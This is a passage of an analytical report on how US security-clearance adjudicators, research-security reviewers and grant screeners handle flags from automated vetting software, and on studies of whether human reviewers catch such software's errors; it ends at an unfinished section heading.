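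For each area, the guidelines explain the concern and list the conditions that could disqualify someone and those that could mitigate the concern. An alcohol-related incident away from work, such as Joan's drunk-driving charge, can raise a concern even if it happened only once. An adjudicator can set the concern aside if the behaviour was so infrequent that it is unlikely to recur and casts no doubt on her judgment now.

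The adjudicator must then consider the whole person by weighing all available reliable information, favourable and unfavourable. They use nine general factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, their motive, and whether anyone could use the conduct to put pressure on them. If the person already holds a clearance, the adjudicator also considers whether they reported the problem voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and sought help. Joan's prompt report therefore counts formally in her favour.

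The guidelines don't assign points or weights. They call for "an overall common sense judgment", under which one serious issue, or several small ones together, can be enough to refuse someone. In *The Whole-Person Concept*, Jones compares the process to a scale, with the disqualifying fact on one side and the person's answer on the other. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but unlike scales, adjudicators may reach different results from the same facts.

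Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, but the ban on acting on unverified information suggests that only uncertainty about what the established facts mean should count against the person. If it is uncertain whether a record is correct, the case needs more investigation. If adjudicators treated a flag as a doubt in itself, any flag that nobody had disproved would count against the employee, and human review would do little to contain the software's errors. Adjudicators' work includes judging whether an investigation is sufficient and going back to the investigators if it isn't, according to *HCM.A2-5 Vetting Adjudication*, a description of the work by ACT-IAC, a government and industry technology group.

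Some evidence can't justify a refusal by itself. Adjudicators may not draw a negative inference from mental-health counselling alone, or take adverse action solely because an examiner read a polygraph chart as deceptive. They need other significant information. The polygraph wording dates from 2017 and covers only polygraph examinations, though it would be natural to apply the same limit to a credibility score from a camera.

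The end of periodic reinvestigations has made the whole-person judgment harder to carry out. The 2018 directive described automated checks as a supplement to those reinvestigations. An alert usually concerns one event. Unless investigators look further, the adjudicator has to judge it against a file that may be years old, and good conduct since then may have left no record. This kind of work was already common in 2020. DCSA's *Report on the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's Personnel Vetting Mission* (2020) put the Pentagon adjudicators' inventory at about 76,000 decisions, including some 42,000 customer requests, incident reports and alerts, and nearly 32,000 completed investigations.

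### One debt, two outcomes

Suppose Luis Ortega, the mechanic with the Secret clearance, has been at the air base for three years when his credit report shows four debts that are each more than 120 days overdue. They total $24,000. An analyst confirms that the debts are his, and the lenders confirm the amounts. The credit report is the same in both of the following cases.

In one, Luis's wife lost her job and the family fell behind. Luis told his security officer when the first debt passed 120 days, as the reporting rules require, so the case may reach the adjudicator through his own report before any alert. He went to a non-profit credit counsellor, agreed a repayment plan and has made every payment for eight months. Under the guidelines, a job loss counts in a person's favour as a cause beyond their control, provided that they then acted responsibly. Counselling that is working and a good-faith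 effort to repay also count. An adjudicator could reasonably let Luis keep his clearance, perhaps with a warning that he might lose it if he has further trouble.

In the other, Luis borrowed the money to gamble, told nobody, and falsely told the investigator that he had already repaid it. The guidelines list borrowing to gamble as a concern. The lie falls under personal conduct, where a refusal to give truthful answers normally leads to an unfavourable decision. An adjudicator could reasonably revoke his clearance even if he repaid the full $24,000 the next day.

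The case would be less clear-cut if Luis's wife had lost her job, but he had ignored the lenders' letters for a year, reported nothing, and started repaying only after an investigator called. One adjudicator might see a family recovering from trouble and give him a warning. Another might conclude that he had not acted responsibly, and that a payment made under threat of losing his job was poor evidence that he would make the next one. The guidelines don't specify how many payments show good faith. The rule about doubt favours revocation only if the adjudicator has doubts.

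If the concern is serious enough to justify revocation but specific measures could manage the risk, the adjudicator may instead recommend an exception, which lets the person keep their eligibility despite not meeting the standard.

### Whether adjudicators agree

If both decisions are defensible, the result may depend on who reads the file. According to DCSA's 2020 report, more than 100 other departments and agencies made their own adjudicative decisions. All are supposed to apply the same guidelines, but they may set different thresholds.

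There is little public evidence about how often adjudicators agree. GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2001) examined whether Pentagon adjudicators consistently documented all significant adverse conditions in Top Secret cases, and called for more consistency. It predates the current guidelines by 16 years. More recently, DHRA, the Pentagon body that includes PERSEREC, has claimed that automated adjudication made clearance decisions more consistent. This is almost certainly true of the cases that software approves, since it applies the same fixed list to each one. But the software sends debts like Luis's to humans, and its consistency isn't evidence of how consistently they decide those cases.

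In a direct test, several adjudicators would judge the same files without seeing each other's answers. The files would have to be difficult, because adjudicators could agree on most ordinary files while disagreeing completely about whom to refuse. If two adjudicators each approved 98 percent of cases, roughly the real rate, and chose the other 2 percent at random, they would still agree on 96 percent of cases (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02).

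Researchers could also compare the reasons given in similar cases. DOHA, the Pentagon's hearings office, publishes its hearing and appeal decisions in contractor cases. These would show whether similar debts lead to similar results at that stage. The decisions leave out people who gave up without a hearing and the much larger number whom an adjudicator cleared without one.

### Who can close a flag, and at what risk

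To correct a false alarm, a reviewer needs the authority to dismiss it. Analysts and adjudicators both have this authority on paper. An analyst can stop an alert that concerns the wrong person or falls below the threshold, and an adjudicator can accept that a fact is true and still leave the person's clearance in place. An employer's security officer has no such authority and can only pass on what they know, even if they know that the employee was abroad on the day of the alleged offence.

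For contractors, revoking a clearance requires more formal justification than leaving it in place. To revoke one, the government has to issue a statement of reasons, which the person can contest. A favourable decision must go into a database, but nobody has to defend it at a hearing. This gives a busy adjudicator some reason to dismiss a weak case.

The requirement is reversed for people covered by the Bond Amendment, a law that restricts clearances for certain groups. An agency must record its rationale for waiving the restriction and report its waivers to the Director of National Intelligence each year. Directive 4 also requires agencies to record each disqualification under the law, but not the rationale for it.

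The personal risk is harder to assess. If an adjudicator clears someone who later sells secrets, investigators will probably review the file to find out why. Revoking a harmless mechanic's clearance mostly hurts the mechanic, and few other people will ever hear of it. National Security Law Firm's *Whole-Person Concept (Quick Answer)* goes further, claiming that the real test for approval is whether it would expose the system to future criticism. The firm sells its services to worried applicants and offers this as an opinion, so the claim is weak evidence of how adjudicators think.

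Job insecurity could add to the pressure. A DCSA vacancy notice advertises an adjudicator's post for one year and a day, which the agency may extend by up to three years or make permanent. An adjudicator hoping for an extension has a reason to avoid decisions that might embarrass the agency, but also a reason to close cases quickly.

The high approval rate doesn't suggest that fear drives many refusals, but most of the approved cases probably contained nothing serious, so approving them took no courage. Caution may also cause delay. An adjudicator who is unsure about Luis can keep asking for documents without ever having to defend a decision. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors asked DCSA in September 2026 for figures on the types of alert and how long each takes to resolve. If alerts about debts with a documented explanation stayed open much longer than alerts about mistaken identity,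 that would suggest such caution, though slow replies from lenders could also explain it.

Reviewers may also be reluctant to overrule their own organisation. DCSA both investigates people and makes most clearance decisions. According to a February 2026 legal memo from the Department of War (the Pentagon), military and civilian staff who face losing their eligibility must be able to appear before an authority other than the investigating entity. That safeguard applies only once the government has proposed to act, so it doesn't help someone whose alert is still open.

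### MITRE's study of investigation files

A reviewer with full authority can still pass over a flag without resolving it. MITRE, a non-profit research company that works for the government, has looked for signs of this in real investigations. Its *Behavioral Analysis of Background Investigations* announced a plan to organise 30,000 files and work out which flags mattered most to unfavourable decisions. The project was also meant to show whether software or a human investigator was better at collecting each kind of information.

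MITRE's *Behavioral Analysis of Background Investigations (BABI) Study Phases I and II* describes work that ran from 2022 to 2025 and grew to more than 47,000 cases. The questionnaires, interview notes and records had no consistent structure, so nobody had analysed them systematically before. The researchers put them into a standard form, labelled the contents by hand, and compared cases that ended favourably with those that did not. They then studied specific topics, including debts, crime, cannabis use and the difference between virtual and in-person interviews.

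One analysis examined whether investigators follow up flags. Under the Expandable Focused Investigation system, certain answers on the questionnaire raise a flag that prompts investigators to look further. ClearanceJobs reports that each level of investigation seems to have its own criteria for these flags. Officials had told MITRE they were concerned about whether anyone could trace the flags and see how they were resolved. The researchers searched the records and interview notes for text showing that an investigator had pursued the subject of each flag.

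MITRE has not published the results, so the public can't see how often investigators followed up a flag, though government vetting offices can request a presentation. Even that figure would be hard to interpret. An investigator might ask about a debt, get a satisfactory answer and write nothing down, which would look like neglect. A note about a debt might also come from a routine question rather than the flag.

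These flags matter most where they determine whether a human asks the applicant any questions. DCSA's *Case Types & Forms* states that moderate-risk public trust investigations no longer include an optional enhanced interview unless the paperwork contains such a flag. ODNI's *Approach to Reform* describes the enhanced interview as a way to collect favourable, unfavourable and explanatory information from the person. Without a flag, an applicant in this group may never have that interview, and the investigator loses a chance to notice what the form left out.

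Like the eAdjudication tests, MITRE's comparison shows which facts go with adjudicators' decisions, but not which facts predict that someone will misuse a position of trust. If adjudicators have been too severe about debt for decades, debt will appear in the data as an important factor. MITRE's *Screening & Vetting* warns that current investigation methods grew out of good ideas and anecdotes instead of research into behaviour. The original plan raised the possibility of using the results to build risk-scoring algorithms, which could reproduce adjudicators' habits on a larger scale. To avoid this, the researchers would need to compare the files with what people did after they got their clearances.

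### Structured judgment tools

Giving reviewers a fixed set of questions can make their decisions more consistent. In structured professional judgment, an assessor goes through a list of risk factors, records the evidence for each, and then forms an overall view instead of adding up a score.

James Shappell, who directs DCSA's insider-threat centre, told a webinar that the agency was linking its data to two such tools, MeriTalk reported. WAVR-21 deals with the risk of workplace violence, and TRAP-18 with terrorist radicalisation. Shappell argued that these tools already have research behind them, and that linking them to existing data would show where information is missing and bring a human analyst in sooner. He also hoped they would reduce bias, but warned that AI tools "are only as good as the people who train and implement them."

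The main attraction is that every employee gets the same questions. An analyst who dislikes an employee's politics still has to look for evidence of a threat, a grievance or access to weapons, and a colleague can check the notes afterwards. Gaps are also easier to see, because an unanswered question leaves a blank.

Research on these tools supports DCSA's plan only if its analysts use them in much the same way as the people in the studies. Software that fills in a factor from personnel records may not judge it as well as a trained assessor who has interviewed the person and read the full case file, and it could treat missing data as a lack of risk. Neither tool is designed to assess other risks, such as a mechanic's gambling debts or a quiet theft of drawings.

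### AI-prepared evidence

Under Mark Nehmer's plan for DCSA, the human would receive a package of evidence that AI has already assembled through many small decisions. He told the conference that parts of the process could shrink from months to hours. Defense One also reported his estimate that changes to defence purchasing would require DCSA to handle some 43,000 clearance requests a year.

Nehmer did not say what the small decisions would be. In Luis's case, they might include whether a debt on the credit report is his, whether two entries describe the same loan, whether he reported it in time, and which of his letters are relevant. Software could make many of these decisions quickly, which matters because waiting harms people like him. It could also search for mitigating evidence that an adjudicator in a hurry would miss. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, defended a similar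 division of work for vetting academics. In Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026), he said that automated tools should help human analysts "assess context and intent."

Small errors can add up. If a package depends on ten small decisions and the software gets each one right 98 percent of the time (an invented rate), the chance that all ten are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, assuming the errors are independent. Nearly one package in five would contain at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes would make no difference, and people who assemble files by hand make mistakes too.

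Critics could object that the contents of the package may determine the outcome before the adjudicator reads it. Suppose Luis sends in his repayment plan as a blurred photograph and the software classes it as irrelevant. The package then lists debts of $24,000 and no evidence of repayment. A careful adjudicator who relies only on the evidence on the screen could revoke his clearance. The adjudicator would still have made the final decision, but without the decisive evidence, because the software had removed it.

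This differs from automation bias because it can happen even when the adjudicator doesn't defer to the machine. An adjudicator who distrusts AI and reads every page would reach the same result unless they thought to ask for what was missing. Experiments on whether people accept a machine's recommendation do not settle this part of the problem.

A structured tool makes this kind of omission easier to catch, because it sets the questions in advance. DCSA could combine the two designs by building each package around the mitigating conditions in the guidelines. For Luis, the software would have to show what it found on the cause of the debt, on counselling and on repayment, and list the documents it had rejected. An adjudicator who saw "repayment: one document, unreadable" would know to ring him. Reviewing such a package would take longer than reading a summary, and the adjudicator would still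 depend on the software to list every document.

DCSA's 2026 plan for personnel vetting aims to make its gains in speed permanent and to "prove the quality behind them". The agency could test the packages by giving one adjudicator the package and another the complete file for the same difficult cases, without telling either what the other decided. Some disagreement would be normal, so DCSA would also need pairs of adjudicators who both had the complete file as a baseline. If the mixed pairs disagreed much more often, the agency could check those cases for documents that the software had left out.

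## Screening researchers for foreign ties

An adjudicator who considers Luis Ortega's debts works from published guidelines, and Luis can contest a revocation. A university scientist whom the Pentagon suspects of improper foreign ties has fewer protections. The Pentagon pays many university scientists for fundamental research, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* distinguishes from classified research and from later development work. These scientists can publish their results, so they don't need a clearance for the research. The government is concerned about improper foreign influence, which in GAO's *Research Security* (2026) includes the misuse of research money and findings and interference by foreign governments.

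### Disclosures that nobody checked

Scientists who apply for Pentagon grants must disclose their other funding and outside posts. In May 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that these disclosures had gone unchecked. The inspector general's website lists the report, *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025), as classified and offers no redacted version, but Defense News obtained a copy through an open records request.

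According to that investigation, which Military Times also published, two overseers were responsible for more than 27,000 research awards. If each had spent 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, they would have had about nine minutes per award. The military branches have their own reviewers, so some awards may have had a closer look. But about 80 percent of the Air Force funding transactions that the evaluators sampled lacked documents that could reveal a problematic relationship. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, also admitted skipping a required annual check on whether researchers named in progress reports had joined banned talent programmes. Foreign governments use these programmes to reward scientists for actions such as handing over intellectual property.

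When Defense News asked about extra staff, a Pentagon official pointed to a January 2026 memorandum that orders a search for automated tools. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the Pentagon will develop automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable". It will also carry out further annual spot checks, expand training and keep its risk reviews in one repository.

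A shared repository of risk assessments could prevent some wasted work. In its 2025 report on Pentagon-funded research, *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Pentagon bodies did not share their risk assessments, even when assessing the same person. But the repository could also spread one office's mistaken flag to all the others.

### Who reviews a flag

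Each military branch or defence agency can design its own security review, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New US Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews*. GAO describes a common outline in which the branch or agency's grant staff review a proposal further if an initial review finds a risk that may need action. They consider factors such as foreign funding, foreign affiliations and talent programmes, and decide whether action is required, recommended or unnecessary. Action can include removing the scientist from the project. The university can appeal to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

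This process covers ties that a scientist has properly disclosed. For the more serious accusation of hiding a tie, the Pentagon had only a draft policy as of August 2025, although GAO had recommended a written procedure in December 2020. When it announced the January memorandum, the Pentagon did not say who will review the new tools' flags, what standard of proof the reviewers will apply, or whether the scientist will see the evidence.

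The Pentagon has also refused to explain how it weighs the evidence. It told Defense News that its standard practice is "to not provide specifics regarding the criteria and weighting for threat assessments", whether people or software carry them out. Scientists can learn from its published risk matrix that a foreign post may count against them, but not how much, or whether software will consider anything else. Some secrecy is reasonable, since someone who knew the cut-off could arrange their ties to stay below it. But the government publishes its guidelines for access to classified information, which suggests that it could disclose more here. Gisela Perez Kusakawa, who directs the Asian American Scholar Forum, complained that the Pentagon had not even said what types of data the tools will collect, which adds to fears of ethnic profiling.

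The right of reply belongs mainly to the university, as the formal recipient of the grant. People GAO interviewed said a university may put its relationship with the funder ahead of defending an employee. One said the accused often get too little information to dispute the charge. The Association of American Universities notes that the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify individuals it suspects of knowingly working with institutions on a restricted list, and establishes an appeals procedure. A scientist whose university quietly drops them from a proposal after a flag may never receive that notice or a chance to appeal.

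### Two errors in the House committee's report

The House committee's report shows how a flag can be wrong before it reaches an agency. The committee identified about 1,400 papers, published between June 2023 and June 2025, that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved collaboration with Chinese institutions. Just over half involved institutions linked to China's defence research and industry. The committee used publication data from an AI platform, and people then investigated the institutions and authors, mainly using Chinese-language sources. Military Times describes two errors in the results.

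Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, co-wrote a 2025 paper on single-electron transistors. The House Select Committee on the CCP stated that research offices of the US Air Force and Navy had funded the paper, but the paper only referred to other work that the US military had funded.

A competent reviewer would have asked whether the grant paid for this paper, and could have found out by reading the passage that mentions the funding, looking up the grant and, if necessary, calling the office that awarded it. Software that searches papers for funders' names can find "Air Force" whether or not the grant paid for the paper, so a match does not show that it did.

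The other error concerns the Wuhan National Laboratory for Optoelectronics, a state-backed laboratory with a military research department. The committee treated it as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, according to Military Times. The laboratory had supported only one of the essays, which had no American authors and no US federal funding. The reviewer needed to check who wrote and funded each essay. Someone who treated the collection as a single work could have seen American authors, American funders and a Chinese laboratory and wrongly concluded that they had worked together.

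This correction may invalidate all of the committee's example or only part of it. The committee describes "at least nine research projects" involving the laboratory and US researchers, and cites nine sources. The example fails completely if the nine essays are those projects, but if the collection is only one of the nine sources, the other eight may be sound.

The committee declined to comment on either case, and nobody has shown whether software or a person made the mistakes, though people published them either way. Two errors are too few to estimate how many of the 1,400 papers the committee misread, and its main finding could still be right. But both errors were in case studies that the committee had chosen as examples and had good reason to check with particular care.

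The errors could affect scientists because the January memorandum orders a year-long "damage assessment" of selected research, including cases the committee flagged. Officials can correct the errors by starting from the original papers and grant records rather than the committee's descriptions, which may lead them to repeat the mistakes.

### Co-authorship and affiliation as proxies

A proxy is an easily observed fact that stands in for one that is harder to observe. Co-authorship is a proxy for sharing knowledge, and affiliation is a proxy for working on an institution's behalf. Suppose Anna Keller, a materials scientist in Ohio, publishes a paper with 11 other people. One of them did the measurements as a student in her laboratory, moved to a Chinese university before the paper appeared, and listed that university as their affiliation. A database now links Anna to the university, although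 she has never worked with it.

To judge a researcher's co-authorship with a scientist in China, a reviewer would need to know when and where the work took place, what each author contributed, and whether the collaboration continues. Under current rules, such co-authorship is not enough to deny someone a grant. The Pentagon must also consider the person's disclosed funding and affiliations, so missing disclosure forms make it harder to correct a misleading impression created by co-authorship.

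The China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign begun under the first Trump administration, shows that people can make these mistakes without software. Prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to Military Times. About 30 percent of the initiative's 77 cases involved academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese partners or funding. Often the rules had not required disclosure, or the alleged partners or funding did not exist.

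Toby Smith, a senior vice president at the Association of American Universities, blames the use of proxies. He says that investigators mistook co-authorship for direct contact or shared access to data, and old ties for current partnerships. He expects AI systems trained on citation and affiliation records to inherit these assumptions. This is plausible, but outsiders can't test it on the Pentagon's tools without knowing the tools' criteria.

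Proxies can also miss real deception. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to Pentagon investigators about taking part in a Chinese talent programme. A list of his joint papers alone would not have revealed the arrangement.

In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) found nearly 1,800 papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that US institutions had written with laboratories that China itself designates as defence laboratories. Of these, 313 acknowledged US federal funding. Although they advocate stricter controls, Stoff, Sava and Eads accept that such counts give little insight into the nature of a partnership, and that a paper may describe work done several years earlier. However, they also found examples of substantial, continuing partnerships.

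Of the five research funders that GAO examined, only the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collects data that can be used to check whether suspicion falls unfairly on particular groups. China was involved in 570 of the 657 allegations of foreign influence that NIH had received by November 2024, and Asian researchers faced allegations at a higher rate than any other racial group. If NIH had pursued Asian researchers on weaker evidence, we might expect a smaller share of their cases to end in serious violations. GAO found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in that share.

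This is moderately reassuring, but it depends on officials having judged the cases fairly after opening them. It also doesn't account for the harm to people whose investigations found nothing. The Pentagon told GAO that it has no plans to collect or use demographic data in its foreign influence reviews, so nobody will be able to run the same check on its new tools.

### The case for automation and the case for expertise

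David Cattler, the former DCSA director, thinks there are too many researchers to screen without automation. He says reviewers are bombarded with alerts, many of them duplicates, and software can direct them to the ones that matter. He also points out that some people deliberately deceive, and argues that human and computer review together are more powerful than either alone. For example, software could find a foreign post listed in a scientist's paper but missing from their disclosure form.

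A rough calculation supports his point about scale. GAO found that five agencies had flagged more than 1,700 possible foreign risks in over 28,000 small-business proposals, or about 6 per 100, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026). At the same rate, 27,000 academic awards would produce about 1,600 flags. Two overseers who reviewed only those flags would have almost two and a half hours for each, instead of nine minutes for each award. The rate may well be higher at universities, since international co-authorship is normal in academic work.

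Software can detect a missing form, but it can't compare a scientist's publications with a disclosure the Air Force never obtained.

Jeffrey Stoff, a Chinese-language linguist who spent 18 years as an intelligence analyst, wants more people who know the language, the culture and the detailed research rules. He would use AI for simple but laborious tasks, such as comparing the organisations in a disclosure form with a list of restricted ones, and have people check the results. His study with Sava and Eads gives a good reason to involve people who know Chinese. Most of the 45 defence laboratories they identified leave "defense" or "national defense" out of their official English names, so a reviewer who reads only the English name could mistake one for a civilian laboratory.

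This kind of expertise can also improve the software. Stoff and colleagues published the known Chinese and English names of all 45 laboratories, so a program could now search for them. People would still have to find new names and explain what an unfamiliar laboratory does.

But knowledge of Chinese would probably not have prevented the House committee's two errors, which were about who had written and paid for particular papers. The committee credits Stoff and Eads with contributing to the data and software behind its findings, though this doesn't mean either of them checked the disputed cases. A scientist in the relevant field might have been more likely to notice that a collection contained separate essays, or that a paper described someone else's experiment.

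How much judgment a reviewer needs also depends on the rule. Stoff and colleagues want Congress to stop federal science funding for people who collaborate with specified foreign entities that pose a security risk. Under that rule, the collaboration would itself be grounds for refusing funding, rather than a proxy for something else. Software could then do more of the screening, and reviewers would not have to guess at a scientist's intentions. They would still have to establish whether the collaboration took place, and a strict ban would block harmless projects along with dangerous ones. For this reason, Smith wants reviewers to keep considering context and proportion.

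### The Transportation Department's screening

The Transportation Department has also started to use AI for this purpose, with even less public explanation. Graham (2026), in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, reported in October that the department was deepening its checks on people and organisations applying for research grants. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links*, Neil Chaudhry, the department's senior adviser on AI, said that its tools examine the lead scientists on shortlisted proposals. The tools look for direct links to Chinese Communist Party leaders or Russian oligarchs, including links through several layers of investment funds.

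Chaudhry said the department did not want "to go on a fishing expedition" and that the checks look for questionable funding, not nationality or skin colour. Screening only the shortlist limits how many people are checked, and funding is closer to the real concern than a joint paper is. But a weak link can look stronger than it is when it runs through a chain of investors. If a Chinese bank provides 10 percent of one fund's money, that fund provides 20 percent of the money in a second fund, and the second fund owns 30 percent of a company, the bank's indirect share of the company is 0.6 percent. A reviewer would need to check how large the stake is and whether it gives the bank any control.

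Chaudhry did not name the AI model or its supplier, or say how many grants the department had checked. The tool does not appear in the department's latest public inventory of its AI systems. The Labor Department has at least documented the role of its own AI tool, which checks grant documents for anomalies and delays. According to a document quoted in FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*, that tool's findings are advisory and all decisions are left "fully in human hands". That phrase alone doesn't establish what the humans must check.

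According to MeriTalk's *DOT’s Chaudhry Says Trust Is Key to Scaling AI Across Government*, Chaudhry considers an AI tool ready for wider use when reviewers can't distinguish its work from people's in a blind comparison. He was speaking generally, not about the grant screening, and the test would suit it poorly. Software that wrongly treated co-authorship as partnership could pass, because human investigators made the same mistake in the China Initiative. The department would need to check the software's accuracy against past cases in which it has already established who paid whom.

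## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

A reviewer can have the right documents, enough time and full authority to dismiss a flag, and still uphold it because the software raised it. Human review can catch the machine's errors only if reviewers form their own view of the evidence. Researchers have tested whether recruiters, pathologists, military cadets and members of the public do so. Vetting staff work with different evidence and under different pressures, so the results apply to them only partly.

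### Four causes of a wrong decision

Suppose an analyst upholds the alert that links Joan Pruett to another woman's fraud charge. The analyst may have trusted the software too much, which is called automation bias. They may have started from the match score at the top of the screen and adjusted too little after reading the details, which is anchoring. They may have stopped reading closely after a hundred similar alerts, which is alert fatigue. Or they may have doubted the match but passed it on anyway to avoid blame, which is defensive upholding.

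The case record looks the same whichever of these happened. To tell them apart, an agency would have to vary one factor at a time and see whether decisions change.

| Cause | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Give reviewers the same file and conclusion, credited to software for some and to a colleague for others |
| Anchoring | Show the same file with a score of 30 to some reviewers and 90 to others |
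| Alert fatigue | Put the same alert early in one analyst's shift and late in another's |
| Defensive upholding | Ask reviewers for an anonymous opinion as well as an official decision |

The test for automation bias must compare flags raised by software with flags raised by people, because people also defer to each other. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, cites earlier research in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. If analysts uphold a colleague's mistaken flag as readily as the software's, their problem is deference in general, and having people raise the flags would not fix it.

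Moving towards someone else's estimate is often sensible. Researchers measure how far people move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst first thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the fraud record is Joan's, sees a score of 80 percent, and settles on 50, the weight they gave the advice is (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent, and that people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. But an analyst who moves halfway towards every score gives wrong scores as much weight as right ones.

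### Telling two faces apart

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people spot the mistakes of four commercial face-recognition programs without seeing the programs' decisions. They collected pairs of photographs of different people that the programs had wrongly matched. Each of 801 untrained volunteers looked at nine such pairs and three pairs that showed the same person, and rated how certain they were that the two faces matched. The volunteers had no time limit.

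The false matches came from three levels of strictness. At the loosest, a program wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers; at the strictest, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches from the loosest level and 21 percent of those from the strictest. They caught about 79 percent of the hardest errors but also rejected a third of the true matches.

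A high catch rate can come from good eyesight or from a habit of answering "different". Sensitivity, written d′, separates the two:

d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who guesses accepts equal shares of true and false matches and scores 0. At the strictest level, the volunteers accepted 67 percent of true matches and 21 percent of false ones, which gives 0.44 − (−0.81), or about 1.25 (the study's figure is 1.24, from unrounded shares). At the loosest level, the score was 1.81. With a sensitivity of 1.24, a reviewer who leaned towards neither answer would be right about 73 percent of the time. The volunteers rejected 79 percent of false matches because they leaned towards answering "different". They may have done so because nine of their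 twelve pairs were different.

At strict settings, the share of errors that volunteers caught fell from about 91 to 79 percent, and the share they missed more than doubled. These results don't support the claim in the study's discussion that detection fell by more than half.

A strict setting still lets far fewer false matches past reviewers overall. In a million comparisons between strangers, a setting of 1 in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who missed 8.5 percent would let about 85 through, while a setting of 1 in 100,000 produces about 10, and reviewers who missed 21 percent would let about 2 through. But reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors when the software is strict, because the false matches that remain are the closest lookalikes.

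If both kinds of error count equally, reviewers who catch 79 percent of false matches and reject a third of true ones reduce mistakes only when about 30 percent or more of the matches are false. Below that, they reject more true matches than false ones. The actual threshold may be lower, since Edakoth and colleagues chose the true pairs that the programs had scored lowest.

An analyst who checks Joan's alert compares names, dates and court papers, so these percentages don't apply directly, but the pattern probably does. Stricter matching software would stop sending the analyst records about women with different birth dates, but would still send those about a Joan Pruett born on the same day in the same county. Unlike the volunteers, the analyst can ask for more evidence. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better than their volunteers, but warn that reviewers who see the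 program's decision may do worse.

The four programs were about equally accurate, but volunteers accepted false matches from one almost twice as often as from another. An agency that compared products only on accuracy could therefore buy the one whose mistakes its staff are least likely to notice.

### Advice in plain view

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a résumé-screening experiment in which participants saw advice from a simulated AI. The University of Washington team recruited 575 adults in the United States online, 528 of whom gave usable data. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was not qualified for the job. The AI favoured the white candidates in some rounds and the Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates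 in others.

Without advice, or with even-handed advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, advice that always favoured white candidates raised the chance of a mostly white selection from 49 to 90 percent, while advice that always favoured non-white candidates lowered it to 9 percent. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices matched it closely, with no statistically significant difference. Even people who rated the advice as poor followed it in some conditions.

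This is strong evidence that biased advice can go uncorrected in human review, but it doesn't show that people ignore evidence against the software. The four good candidates were equally qualified, so a participant lost nothing by taking the machine's suggestion in any one round. The bias existed only in the pattern across rounds, and each participant saw four rounds. A research-security officer who reviews one scientist flagged for foreign co-authorship is in a similar position. Each decision may be defensible even if the software flags one group far more often than another, and only someone who looks at all the decisions together could tell.

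The participants were also not professionals, and some were not paying attention. They chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, in 345 of 2,300 rounds. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds from the results.

For an older experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which applicants were good at mathematics and could check the recruiters' judgments. He paid recruiters a bonus for accuracy. Most had help from an AI, and he told them how accurate it was.

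| AI's own accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

(The figures for recruiters with AI combine Dell'Acqua's baseline with the effects he estimated.)

Dell'Acqua concluded that a better AI can lead people to "fall asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50 percent longer on each application, which is good evidence that those with the better AI made less effort. There is only weak evidence that they also made worse decisions. The gap between 75 and 74 percent could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and only a second measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence, came close to showing a real difference (p of about 0.05).

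Later accounts have made the result sound stronger. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, from a popular book, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The table also supports an argument for more automation. An employer who accepted every answer from the 85 percent AI would have been right 85 percent of the time, while the recruiters who reviewed those answers were right 74 percent of the time. The recruiters' problem was that they overruled the AI in the wrong cases, not that they followed it too often overall. However, these recruiters had little information that the AI lacked. Someone who reviews Joan's hospital bill can ring her insurer, and what the insurer says is a much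 better reason to overrule a machine than a second look at the same page.

### Experts and trained staff

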